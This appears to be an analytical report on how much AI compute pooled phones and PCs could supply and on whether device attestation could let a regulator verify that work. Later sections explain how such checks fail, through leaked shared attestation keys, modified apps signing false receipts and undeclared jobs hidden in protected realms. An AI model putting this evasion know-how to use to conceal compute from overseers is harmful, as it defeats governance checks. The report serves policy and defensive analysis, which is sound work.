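Salad pays owners of gaming PCs to run customers' jobs, and Acurast does the same with phones. Such companies like to advertise how many devices have joined, but an analyst can't judge capacity without knowing the hours online and the work completed. If 100,000 phones average 5 TOPS, sustain 30% of that and run for eight hours a day, together they have the arithmetic capacity of 25 H100s. If they are all top-end phones with 40 TOPS, and the other assumptions stay the same, they have that of about 200.

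Apple runs a network of this kind on its own staff's computers, which Li, Flint and colleagues (2026) describe in *Minions*. A server splits each job into subtasks and lists them in a database. Idle Macs request a subtask, download the inputs and the model, run the subtask on their graphics processors and upload the results. Each working Mac sends a signal every five minutes. If the signals stop, because someone has closed the laptop or wants its full power back, the server relists the subtask for another Mac. Tom's Hardware's *Apple researchers turn idle Macs into a virtual GPU cloud with ‘Minions’* interprets the design as running a whole model on each Mac rather than splitting a model between machines.

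Li and colleagues report that some jobs that used to wait more than ten hours for a data-centre chip now often start within minutes. This comes from real use, but it measures waiting time rather than output. The paper doesn't say how many Macs there are, how many tokens they process or how often they fail, so nobody outside Apple can convert the network into H100-equivalents. It also puts the infrastructure cost at zero, which, as Tom's Hardware notes, leaves out electricity and wear.

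Apple's experience offers some evidence of how willing people are to lend their machines. Participation is informal, and teams sometimes ask colleagues on Slack to switch the program on. Some staff worried about sending data to machines outside their own part of the company, so Apple lets teams set up separate pools. People sending data to strangers' machines would have more reason to worry. Apple can also rely on its employees not to fake results, and Li and colleagues don't describe any check that the returned outputs are correct.

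### Why home connections defeat ordinary training

Minions only does inference, and Apple leaves training to future work. The usual way to train on several machines is *data parallelism*. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own examples. A gradient is a list of proposed corrections, one for each weight. The machines average their gradients, apply the result and start the next batch together.

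A fast office network can handle this. In *MCCL*, Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with 113.5 million weights on 24 Mac Studios at Skywalker Sound, a film sound studio whose computers are idle at night. For each batch, every Mac had to send about 870 megabytes to average the 454 megabytes of gradients across all 24 machines. The studio's 10-gigabit Ethernet carried nearly all of this data while the Macs were still calculating, so 24 Macs trained the model 23 times as fast as one.

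On the same benchmark, about 5.5 Macs matched one A100, or 1.7 when the A100 used full 32-bit precision. Sasso and colleagues estimate that 100 idle Macs could replace 18 A100s and save about $200,000 a year in cloud fees. The Macs are free only twelve hours a night, so this is equivalent to nine A100s running 24 hours a day. The estimated saving does not account for electricity or interruptions, and the figures for 100 Macs are extrapolated from a test with 24.

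Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second, 167 times slower than the studio's network. Sending 870 megabytes at that speed takes almost two minutes, while the Macs need only 1.3 seconds to process each batch, so they would be idle 99% of the time.

Epoch AI turns this into a limit on model size. A 60-megabit-per-second connection carries 36 billion bits in ten minutes. Each weight needs 32 bits in each direction, so the largest model that can synchronise in that time has about 600 million weights. Even at that size, a run with 100,000 updates would spend nearly two years synchronising. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would need about eight days per update, or about 5,000 years for its roughly 235,000 updates.

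### Sending less

The most important remedy is to synchronise less often. In *DiLoCo*, a method Douillard and others published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the machines combine their changes. Synchronising every 500 steps cuts traffic 500-fold, and Douillard's team found only a small loss of performance.

The loss grows with the number of machines, because more copies drift apart in more directions. Epoch AI cites tests by Charles and others in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eight-fold increase costs as much again, a run on *n* machines needs

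1.5^(log₈ *n*)

times the computation of an ordinary run. For 10,000 machines this is about 6, the figure Epoch AI gives. For ten million it would be 23, but this extends the trend a million-fold beyond the tests, so it could be badly wrong in either direction.

A second remedy is to compress what the machines send. *Quantisation* uses fewer bits for each number, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts traffic four-fold, and going to 4 cuts it eight-fold. *Sparsification* sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both methods discard information, but each machine can limit the loss by storing what it left out and adding it to a later message. Machines can also synchronise one part of the model at a time while they train the rest. Epoch AI reports that combining this staggered synchronisation with DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundred-fold compared with ordinary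 data parallelism.

With these techniques, every machine still has to hold the whole model, along with its gradients and the training algorithm's running averages. This is a bigger problem for consumer devices than for data centres. The weights, gradients and averages together typically take about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with ten billion weights needs 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of any gaming card.

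Splitting the model by layers solves the memory problem, but the machines must exchange intermediate results for every batch. Doubling the width of each layer doubles the data they send but quadruples the calculation, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting as models grow. Long, writing for Pluralis Research, a company that specialises in this approach, says that researchers have trained models with 1.3 billion weights over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed. Pluralis later shrank the intermediate results by up to a hundredfold by forcing them into a narrower range of patterns.

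That restriction could make a model worse, and so could any of the compression methods. Epoch AI judges the overall loss in quality to be modest. Its example is INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights that Prime Intellect trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch AI's capability index, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of computation to train at around the same time. This is weak evidence, because the two models also differ in their training data. INTELLECT-1 also has nearly seven times as many weights, so it takes much more computation to run for a similar score.

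Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour successful attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, and machines can do it with a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest one. They upload only text, and most of the traffic is the new weights they download. A model with 32 billion 16-bit weights is 64 gigabytes, which takes 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits a second. This suits home connections, which usually download faster than they upload.

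### The runs so far, and who could have joined

The table shows what each participant had to supply in the best-known runs. The memory figures are estimates based on model size, assuming 16 bytes per weight for training and 2 for generating text.

| Run | Weights | Division of the work | Memory per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | Each trains a full copy | 160 GB |
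| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | Most generate text for reinforcement learning | 64 GB |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | Each trains a full copy | 1,150 GB |
| Pluralis volunteer run | 7.5 billion | Each holds some layers | A fraction of 120 GB |

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were decentralised in that their machines were in different places and had different owners. Given these memory figures, the participants almost certainly used servers with several data-centre cards each. Holding one training copy of Covenant-72B would take 36 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 machines, and those generating text used four times as much computation as those doing the training. A PC with two or three large gaming cards could have generated the text, but most gamers own one card. The Pluralis volunteer run is the best fit for consumer hardware,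 because splitting the model lets people with small cards take part without limiting the model's size.

By December 2025, the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. This is about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4, and 17 to 170 times less than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The compute used in such runs has grown about twenty-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier training. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years. The largest active network Epoch AI found was Covenant AI's Templar, with an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If it ran at that rate without a break, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 130 days.

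Bandwidth may not prevent large training runs on pooled devices. INTELLECT-1's machines trained for 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 synchronising. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger, which would justify 64 times as much computation. Synchronising while training continues would allow another four-fold increase in computation. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25. Nobody has tested the whole combination at that scale, and each participant would need over two terabytes of memory. Participants would also need fast connections, since INTELLECT-1's seven-minute synchronisation would have taken 44 minutes at 60 megabits a second.

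Epoch AI thinks the harder problem is assembling enough hardware, and it uses two earlier networks to judge how much is possible. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2020. A hundred days at that rate would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train models of GPT-4's generation. Folding@home is the more relevant of the two networks for consumer devices, but the comparison overstates how much training they could do. The peak was temporary, and a training run would lose much of the nominal speed to waiting. Protein simulations also split into independent pieces, so the volunteers' machines didn't have to exchange gradients.

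The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment that Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will assemble if a network pays them, but mining chips can't train AI models. Epoch AI also bases its valuation on the costs of a commercial mining company, which builds large sites with high-capacity power connections. A network that grew the way Bitcoin did would probably end up in warehouses, where an inspector could find it.

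Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralised networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. The lower figure seems the better guide for networks of consumer devices, because it comes from the network that ordinary people joined.

### Ten million phones

How long would ten million phones, each lent for eight hours a day, take to perform 10^25 FLOP? Leave communication aside at first. The phones supply 2.88 × 10^11 phone-seconds a day, so

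days = 10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^11 × *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which one phone does useful training arithmetic. At 1 TFLOP/s (a trillion FLOP/s) the answer is about 35 days. That rate is optimistic but not absurd. A phone rated at 40 TOPS that can sustain 30% of it does 12 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or perhaps 6 trillion at 16 bits, and would have to turn a sixth of those into useful training.

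The measured rates are far lower. Tether took 78 minutes on a Galaxy S25 to fine-tune a model with one billion weights, that is, to train a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set was about 300 short documents, totalling 18,000 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one pass over the documents is about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP, which over 78 minutes is 23 GFLOP/s (23 billion FLOP/s). At that rate, ten million phones would need about 1,500 days.

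The calculation assumes that the phone went through the documents once. Tether doesn't say how many passes the 78 minutes covered, but it says it measured fine-tuning speed as time per epoch, which is one pass. Tether's earlier benchmarks also suggest a single pass. With a 1.7-billion-weight model, one pass took 100 minutes on an Adreno 830 and eight passes took 13 hours. If the documents were the same, the Adreno 830 ran at about 31 GFLOP/s. If the 78 minutes had covered eight passes, the later test would have run about six times faster than the earlier one.

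Padding is a bigger source of doubt. Tether padded each of its 297 samples to 512 tokens, so the phone may have processed 152,000 tokens, most of them blank. In that case it was doing about 195 GFLOP/s, and ten million phones would take about 180 days to finish a job without padding. Tether also used *LoRA*, which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones, skipping about a third of the usual arithmetic. Allowing for this is a smaller correction in the opposite direction, and would lengthen both estimates by half.

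Slow software probably explains much of the gap between 23 GFLOP/s and 1 TFLOP/s. Tether ran the 1.7-billion-weight model on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and one pass took 5.5 minutes. Even if the card processed all the padding, it achieved less than 1% of such cards' theoretical peak of roughly 650 TOPS. Better software could therefore speed up phones considerably and shorten the 1,500 days without any change in hardware.

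Communication and memory are harder to fix. Under the common rule of twenty training tokens per weight, 10^25 FLOP suits a model with about 290 billion weights. Training it takes about 4.6 terabytes of memory, so if each phone could spare 6 gigabytes, every copy of the model would occupy about 770 phones, and each phone would have to stay plugged in or have a substitute ready. The operator could instead train a model small enough for one phone, but training a billion-weight model with 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,700 trillion tokens, over a hundred times what DeepSeek used for V3. Nobody has demonstrated a way around either problem, so the 35 days is an estimate of how much arithmetic the phones could do, not a forecast of a training run.

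Fine-tuning suits phones much better. With LoRA, the machines need to exchange only the added weights. At the setting Tether used, a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs needs only 0.8% as many added weights as it has original ones. For a whole model with a billion weights, the added weights take up roughly 16 megabytes, which a home connection can upload in about two seconds. At the speed Tether measured on the Galaxy S25, a thousand phones could process 110 million tokens in an eight-hour night, the same as about 55 RTX 4090s.

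## Getting a device to attest what it is running

A verifier would want evidence of what software a thousand phones were running before accepting that they spent the night fine-tuning a particular model. Most recent phones can provide some of this evidence through attestation, in the form of signed statements. App developers already use these statements to detect modified phones and altered copies of their apps, and a regulator could ask for them too. But phone makers designed attestation for a narrower purpose, and the statements leave out much of the information needed to track computation.

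### One attestation, step by step

Take an Android phone with an app that sorts documents overnight. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian security company, sets out the exchange between such an app and a server, and Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* lists the checks the server should make. Together they give this sequence:

1. The verifier's server sends the app a fresh random challenge.
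2. The app passes the challenge to the phone's secure hardware and asks it to create a new key pair. The private key stays inside that hardware.
3. The secure hardware issues a certificate for the new key. It contains the challenge, the identity of the app, the permitted uses of the key and a record of how the phone last started up.
4. An attestation key already in the hardware signs the certificate. The phone sends it to the server with a chain of further certificates that leads back to a root key belonging to Google.
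5. The server verifies every signature in the chain and compares the root with the ones Google publishes.
6. The server looks up each certificate on Google's revocation list, which covers keys that Google no longer trusts.
7. The server compares the certificate's contents with its own policy, which might require a particular app and unmodified system software.

The start-up record in step 3 connects the certificate to the phone's software. Keeping such a record is called *measured boot*, whereas secure boot blocks unapproved software from loading. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) notes that many Android phones let their owners unlock the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and install a modified system. Attestation doesn't prevent this, but the record shows that the bootloader is unlocked, so the server can refuse the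 phone. If the phone passes every check, the app can use the new key to sign each batch of results it returns.

These protections can fail if the server doesn't check the certificates properly. Google warns developers not to run the checks on the phone, because a compromised phone could approve its own certificate. An attacker can also extend a genuine chain by adding a certificate that describes a key held outside secure hardware. The signatures may all still be valid, so the server has to use the attestation closest to Google's root and ignore any later ones.

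Attestation keys also have to be issued and, if they leak, revoked. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a "batch" key from Google at the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 receive their keys over the internet instead, which lets Google revoke the key of a single phone. Google scheduled phones with internet-delivered keys to switch to a new root key between February and April 2026. Phones with factory keys stay on the old root, so a verifier has to accept both. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of finding it, though it may wait if it can first give the affected phones new keys.

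### What each system covers

Android key attestation mainly describes a key. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, it is meant to establish whether the key is in hardware, what properties it has and what limits apply to its use. The hardware may be a trusted execution environment on the main processor or a StrongBox, a separate tamper-resistant chip that only some phones have. A related feature, ID attestation, lets a phone prove its serial number. That could stop an operator from counting one phone twice, but the owner would lose some privacy.

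Few apps use key attestation. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of how Android apps store keys, found that only 0.98% of the keys they create come with an attestation certificate. Use was even lower in January 2021, when a scan of 112,886 apps found five that used the feature.

The certificate identifies the app that requested the key, but Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026), in *Aegon*, point out that it doesn't prove the app is unmodified. Google's Play Integrity service adds that check. The phone sends evidence to Google, and Google returns a verdict to the developer's server. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes an app verdict, on whether the app is an unmodified copy that Google Play recognises, and a device verdict. The device verdict has three levels, and Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the requirements since May 2025:

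- The basic level requires a physical Android device with key attestation, but the bootloader may be unlocked.
- The device level also requires a locked bootloader and a certified system image from the manufacturer.
- The strong level adds a security update within the last year.

The basic level is of little use for tracking computation, because Google can't guarantee that the phone isn't acting as a proxy for a virtual copy of Android running elsewhere. The strong level excludes many genuine phones. Google estimated that the update requirement alone would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%. Google also caps usage at 10,000 requests a day by default, so an operator with a million phones would need 100 days to check each one once. Developers who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher limit.

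A regulator can check key attestation certificates itself, but with Play Integrity it depends on Google's servers and on Google's judgement of the evidence.

Apple's equivalent is App Attest. It certifies that a request comes from a genuine copy of an app, as Apple distributed it, on a genuine Apple device. The signing key stays in the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security hardware, and a counter in each signed request guards against replays. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that App Attest does not cover the integrity of the operating system. A service that relies on it has to assume, without being able to verify, that nobody has jailbroken the iPhone (removed Apple's restrictions on its system software). *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) instead describes App Attest and Play Integrity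 together as giving evidence of whether the operating system has been modified. The stricter account is probably safer to rely on, because Breckenridge and colleagues built an app on both services and examined separately what each one returns.

Most recent PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a small security chip or an equivalent inside the processor. It stores the start-up record in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each time a program loads during start-up, the TPM updates a register *R* by the rule

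*R*(new) = hash(*R*(old), hash of the program)

The final value depends on every program that loaded and on their order. Malicious software that loads during start-up can't afterwards restore the value an unmodified PC would have. To attest, the TPM signs the register values together with the verifier's challenge, producing a *quote*. The verifier recalculates the values from a log of what loaded and checks that they match those in the quote.

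*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes Keylime, open-source software that automates this for networks of computers. A registrar confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, and a program on each machine collects quotes, along with records from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measures applications as well as start-up software. In experiments that *PRA-TLS* cites, unexpected system updates caused false alarms, and the experimenters found five ways for an attacker to evade detection.

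False alarms would be much worse on home PCs, which update at different times and whose owners can install almost anything. A regulator would have no short list of approved values to compare the registers with. This is a serious weakness, because gaming cards make up nearly half of the effective capacity estimated earlier.

| System | Where the signing key sits | Evidence about the operating system | Evidence about the app |
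|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | TEE or StrongBox | Boot state when the hardware created the key | Identity of the app that requested the key |
| Play Integrity, strong verdict | Google's servers | Certified image, locked bootloader, update within a year | Match with the copy on Google Play |
| App Attest | Secure Enclave | None | Genuine copy, as Apple distributed it |
| TPM quote | TPM | Hashes of the software loaded at start-up | None without an addition such as IMA |

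### After the software has loaded

All of these systems measure software when it loads. Joia Neto and colleagues describe the result as proof that the right app started on the right operating system, with little evidence about what happens afterwards. An attacker who exploits a bug in a running app can change what it does without touching the file the phone measured.

Breckenridge and colleagues work out how long this leaves a phone unchecked. On Android, their app requests a new Play Integrity verdict whenever it matters, but the verdict can't show whether someone has compromised the core of the operating system since the phone started. The unchecked period therefore runs from the last restart. On an iPhone, it runs from the day the app enrolled, because Apple issues the attestation only once. A phone that joined a project a year ago and last restarted twenty days ago would have gone unchecked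 for twenty days on Android or a year on iOS.

Joia Neto and colleagues propose ARA, a design that would extend attestation into the running app. It uses Permission Overlay Extensions, a recent feature of Arm's processor designs that lets a program divide its memory into zones with different access rights and switch between them with a single instruction. A small trusted loader starts first, and the phone's ordinary attestation covers it. The loader checks the main app against an expected hash, deletes any instruction that would let the app change the access rights, and starts it in a restricted zone. The app can then request services from the trusted zone but can't read or alter that zone's memory.

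In one test, the trusted zone logged an app's path through its own code. The compiler inserts a call wherever the program's next step depends on its data. The trusted zone adds each destination to a log and hashes every full megabyte into a running value, so a compromised app can't rewrite the log. Without ARA, developers would normally keep such a log in a separate process to protect it, which took roughly 30 to 55 times as long. A Python benchmark took 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds with a separate process.

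Joia Neto and colleagues give no times for the same programs without logging, so the slowdown compared with an ordinary app is unknown. In a second test, decrypting a ten-minute, 2-gigabyte video inside the trusted zone took 0.13 seconds longer than decrypting it without protection. Decryption calls the trusted zone much less often than path logging does, so this figure is closer to a best case.

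No commercial device has the necessary Arm feature yet, so the team tested on an emulator and on an existing Arm processor, using a harmless instruction in place of the missing one. The prototype also handles only one thread at a time. A more serious limitation for a regulator is that ARA defends against an attacker who has taken over the app but assumes that the hardware and operating system are sound, so an owner who alters the operating system after start-up could defeat it.

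ARA could still help track compute. The trusted zone could count the documents an app sends to its model and sign the count, which would be more reliable than the app's own count. But this would not measure the arithmetic used to process those documents, because ARA runs on the main processor and most of the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

### The accelerator gap

On a phone or PC, most of the operations that a compute rule would count run on the graphics processor or NPU. None of the systems in the table measures how many operations these chips performed, which model they ran or how long they ran it. If one phone's NPU is idle all night and another's runs continuously, their attestations will look the same.

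Existing TEEs offer little help. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected computing for AI agents, notes that Arm's TrustZone, the TEE technology in most phones, has no built-in way to protect the memory of a separate graphics processor, so it suits small models that run on the main processor. TrustZone also has limited memory and gives outside developers little access.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) would remove some of these limits. It lets a device run ordinary software in *realms*, virtual machines whose memory the hardware closes off from the rest of the system. The operating system still decides when a realm runs and how much memory it gets, but it can't read or change what is in that memory. Firmware of about 27,000 lines of code enforces this and signs an attestation of what each realm contained when it launched. Owners of protected software would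 otherwise have to trust the *hypervisor*, the program that manages virtual machines, which has about 300,000 lines. An attacker who compromised the operating system after start-up could stop a realm from running but shouldn't be able to alter it.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses realms to protect AI agents on edge devices. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. AgenTEE puts the agent's code, the software that runs the model, and any outside apps each in its own realm. Each company involved checks its realm's attestation, then sends it secret material, such as model weights, over an encrypted connection. The realms exchange data through shared memory that the operating system can't read.

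No commercial CCA hardware was available in April 2026, so the team used a CCA prototype on a cheap development board. With Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion weights, a typical chatbot query took 289.55 seconds in AgenTEE and 277.80 seconds with ordinary programs, so AgenTEE was 4.2% slower. The slowdown stayed below 5.15% across two models and two test agents.

That overhead is small, but nearly five minutes per query is far too slow for practical use. The board is less powerful than a modern phone, and the model ran without an accelerator. On a phone with a fast NPU, confining the model to the main processor would probably slow it much more than the realm does. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a coming extension of CCA to let realms use graphics processors and NPUs securely. This extension would matter most to a regulator because it would link the accelerator to software that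 the device has attested.

Even then, the attestation would not identify the model, because it covers the public software that the realm loads at launch, before it receives the weights. The realm's software would have to hash the weights and sign the hash, along with a count of the work done. AgenTEE also excludes physical attacks from its threat model, which is reasonable for protecting companies' secrets from software but less so for a regulator who doesn't trust the person holding the phone. Since the operating system can't inspect a realm, an operator could also use one to hide an undeclared job from the phone's user.

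A more direct remedy would be a meter inside the accelerator. Ansari rates such meters for data-centre chips as still needing research and development, partly because nobody has built a working prototype. One proposal would put 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each able to cut off computation once the chip has used its allowance. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The H100 already has counters for its operations and memory traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

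Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. A programme that began now would reach wide deployment between 2032 and 2034. The estimate is for AI accelerators, and makers of phone processors would need some reason to take part. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a later survey of ways to govern inference, rates its mechanisms on evidence from large commercial providers and treats consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

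### Signed receipts

A phone without a meter can still sign a claim about what it did. A *compute receipt* would be a signed record of which computation took place, how large it was and when it happened. The closest recent proposal is Aegon, which Baskaran and colleagues designed for copyright licensing. An AI program on an Android phone would sign a receipt whenever it used a licensed article. Each receipt contains an identifier, the licence transaction, the time, a hash of the article and details of the phone's security hardware. The phone stores receipts while offline and later uploads them in batches of up to 100.

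A central broker checks that the phone's certificate chain leads to Google's root and that the bootloader is locked. It then verifies the signature, checks the article's hash against the publisher's record, and discards duplicate receipts and any more than seven days old. For compute receipts, a designer could replace the article's hash with hashes of the model and the input documents, and add the claimed number of operations.

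Aegon exists only as a design. Baskaran and colleagues target signing times under 100 milliseconds on a StrongBox in 95% of cases, and receipts smaller than 4 kilobytes. At those limits, signing a separate receipt for each of the 36,000 documents in the overnight job would take an hour and produce 144 megabytes of receipts, while the phone's NPU could sort the documents in half an hour at its rated speed. A compute scheme should sign batches instead, because one receipt for the whole job would take a tenth of a second.

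Because Aegon relies on key attestation, a modified app could use a genuine key to sign a false receipt. Baskaran and colleagues plan to add Play Integrity to address this. The receipt's timestamp comes from the phone, whose owner controls the clock, so it shows little more than that the receipt existed when the broker received it. Baskaran and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could obtain an article through Aegon and quietly copy the text into a second system, which only audits and statistical anomalies might reveal. A compute scheme has the same problem with undeclared jobs, so the total from its receipts covers only declared work.

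### A phone that passes every check

Suppose the phone that sorts 36,000 documents overnight passes every available test. At eleven in the evening its StrongBox certifies a new key, and Play Integrity returns the strong verdict and recognises the app. At seven the phone returns the labels with a receipt for 7.2 × 10^16 operations, signed with the new key. Nobody has leaked a key or broken any of the hardware. A regulator may conclude that:

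- the signature on the receipt comes from a key in secure hardware, which the phone created after receiving that night's challenge;
- the phone had last started with a locked bootloader and a certified system, and had received a security update within the past year;
- the app was the published version when Google checked it.

The regulator may not conclude that:

- the app and operating system were still unmodified at three in the morning;
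- the phone sorted the documents itself, since the operator could have designed the published app to forward them to another machine;
- the app used the declared model, if it downloaded the weights after installation;
- the NPU performed 7.2 × 10^16 operations, or did no other work that night;
- the owner has no other devices.

The regulator can strengthen some of these conclusions by examining the app's code. If the published version always runs the model on the phone, hashes the weights before using them and counts its work correctly, then someone could produce a false receipt only by compromising the app or the operating system after loading. One careful review could support the receipts from every phone running that version, though each update would need a new review. This is the strongest argument for attestation on consumer devices, because an app may run on a million phones, too many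 to inspect by hand.

A review of one app doesn't cover the others on the phone. The receipt accounts for only about 21% of the computation the NPU could do in eight hours at 30% of its rated speed, and a second app could have used the rest.

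## Handling devices with weak or no secure hardware

The phone that passed every check kept its key in a StrongBox. Most phones lack one and protect their keys less well, and some devices cannot sign an attestation at all. A verifier has to decide how much to trust each kind of device and how to treat owners whose devices cannot attest.

### What the phones in use can prove

Android can store a key in three ways. Software storage protects the key from a malicious app. A TEE also protects it from a compromised operating system. A StrongBox protects it from both, and from someone who attacks the hardware. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) measures how common each type of storage is, using tests that Google ran on about 600 million Android devices in spring 2024. It groups devices by memory, a rough guide to price. The last two columns come from multiplying the paper's figures.

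| Memory | StrongBox | TEE only | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB or more | 8.7% | 88.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 to 12 GB | 7.2% | 92.1% | 0.7% |
| Up to 5 GB | 0.2% | 92.5% | 7.3% |

StrongBox was becoming more common. Among devices made in 2024 with more than 5 gigabytes of memory, 11.5% had it, so adoption is probably higher now. Even so, a rule requiring StrongBox would have excluded nine in ten of the best-equipped Android devices and nearly all of the cheapest. iPhones are more uniform because every current model has Apple's Secure Enclave.

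Old software is a more common weakness than missing hardware. *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026) reports that 43.6% of active Android devices ran Android 13 or older in October 2026. UNIAN's *Названо найпопулярнішу у світі версію Android* puts Android 13 alone at 11.8%, which leaves 31.8% on Android 12 or older. Google stopped issuing security patches for Android 12 at the end of March 2025 (heise online, *End of Android 12 and 12L*) and for Android 13 in March 2026 (heise online, *Android 13*).

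A regulator that accepted only phones with a security update from the past year would exclude most of the 31.8% today and most of the 43.6% by spring 2027. These are estimates, because a phone's Android version doesn't reliably show when it was last patched. A manufacturer can keep patching an old version after Google stops, and a phone with Android 16 may have missed several updates.

The version figures also omit devices without Google services, including many phones sold in China. According to International Business Times' *Android 17 Stuck on Just 1% of Phones Four Months After Launch*, the figures cover devices that connected to the Google Play Store during one week. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that anyone can build a device on the open-source version of Android without permission or registration, and that no single register of manufacturers exists. A verifier can't trace such a device's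 key back to Google, so it would have to judge each manufacturer separately, including some it has never heard of.

### Gaming PCs and home appliances

Windows 11 officially requires a TPM, and some online games, such as *Valorant*, won't run on Windows 11 unless the TPM and secure boot are switched on. Many gamers therefore already accept a check on how their PC starts. But that check doesn't cover the graphics card, which does nearly all the AI work. Nvidia's H100 can sign a statement about its firmware and settings, but its GeForce gaming cards have no equivalent. Consoles have strong security hardware, but the console maker controls it, so a regulator would need the maker's help.

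Home appliances vary more. A smart television may run Android and have a TEE, while a thermostat or washing machine may have only a microcontroller, a very simple processor with a few kilobytes of memory. It would take about 250 million microcontrollers, each performing 8 million operations a second, to match one H100, so a verifier measuring total AI compute can safely ignore them.

### How attestation fails

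A phone's secure hardware signs a record of how the phone started, but the boot software supplies that record. If the boot software has a flaw that lets a modified system load while the record still shows a locked bootloader, the secure hardware will sign a false statement with a genuine key. An update can repair most of the boot software, but the first instructions are fixed in the chip at manufacture, so a flaw in them is permanent. A verifier can respond to such a flaw only by placing less trust in every phone with that chip.

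The code that makes the signatures can be faulty too. Common signature schemes need a new random number for each signature, and an outsider who can predict those numbers may be able to work out the private key. Moghimi and colleagues found weak random values in signatures from some phones. Unisoc, which makes processors mainly for cheaper phones, confirmed a vulnerability in its latest TEE software, and Google traced a set of weak keys to a flaw it had already fixed. Moghimi and colleagues suspect that security specialists examine low-end devices less rigorously. If so, low-end phones, which are the least likely to have a StrongBox, are also the most likely to have a badly made TEE.

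Physical attack is a greater concern for compute verification than for ordinary phone security because the phone's owner may be the attacker. Mayrhofer and colleagues assume that an attacker may get hold of an Android phone, but their examples are thieves, border officials and abusive partners, from whom the owner needs protection. An owner has the phone for years, knows its passcode and can buy identical phones to practise on.

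A TEE shares the main processor and offers little protection against someone who opens the phone. StrongBox chips must pass a laboratory assessment against highly capable attackers, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026). Separate security hardware can still fail. In *Data Security on Mobile Devices*, Zinkus, Jois and Green (2021) found strong evidence that in 2018 GrayKey, a police tool, could guess the passcodes of iPhones with a Secure Enclave, which is supposed to limit guessing. They think a software flaw was the most likely explanation. GrayKey recovered passcodes to read people's data, so the case doesn't show that anyone could forge an attestation.

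One phone's computing power is rarely worth a physical attack, but a key that many phones share could be.

### One leaked key, many false phones

Google had at least 100,000 phones share each factory-installed attestation key, because any app that asked for an attestation could have used a unique key to track the phone. A certificate signed with a shared key therefore shows that the signer has that batch's key, but doesn't identify the phone. Someone with a copy of the key can sign certificates for thousands of phones that don't exist, giving each its own new key pair so that they look like separate devices to the verifier.

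A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how these keys leak. Manufacturers are supposed to protect the keys so that a copy taken from one phone is useless on another. Some have instead shipped phones with key files in an unprotected format meant for testing. Google forbids this, but its automated certification tests can't reliably detect it.

Barnes and Willden explain that once Google learns of a leak, it can publicly list the key as revoked, which is permanent, or suspended, which is temporary. Either way, every honest phone in the batch starts to fail the check. A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor tool for spreading malware, since criminals would need a steady supply and have cheaper ways to defraud people. This is less reassuring for compute verification, because A-SIT Plus finds leaked keys most useful to attackers who control the devices themselves, as an operator that invents phones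 does.

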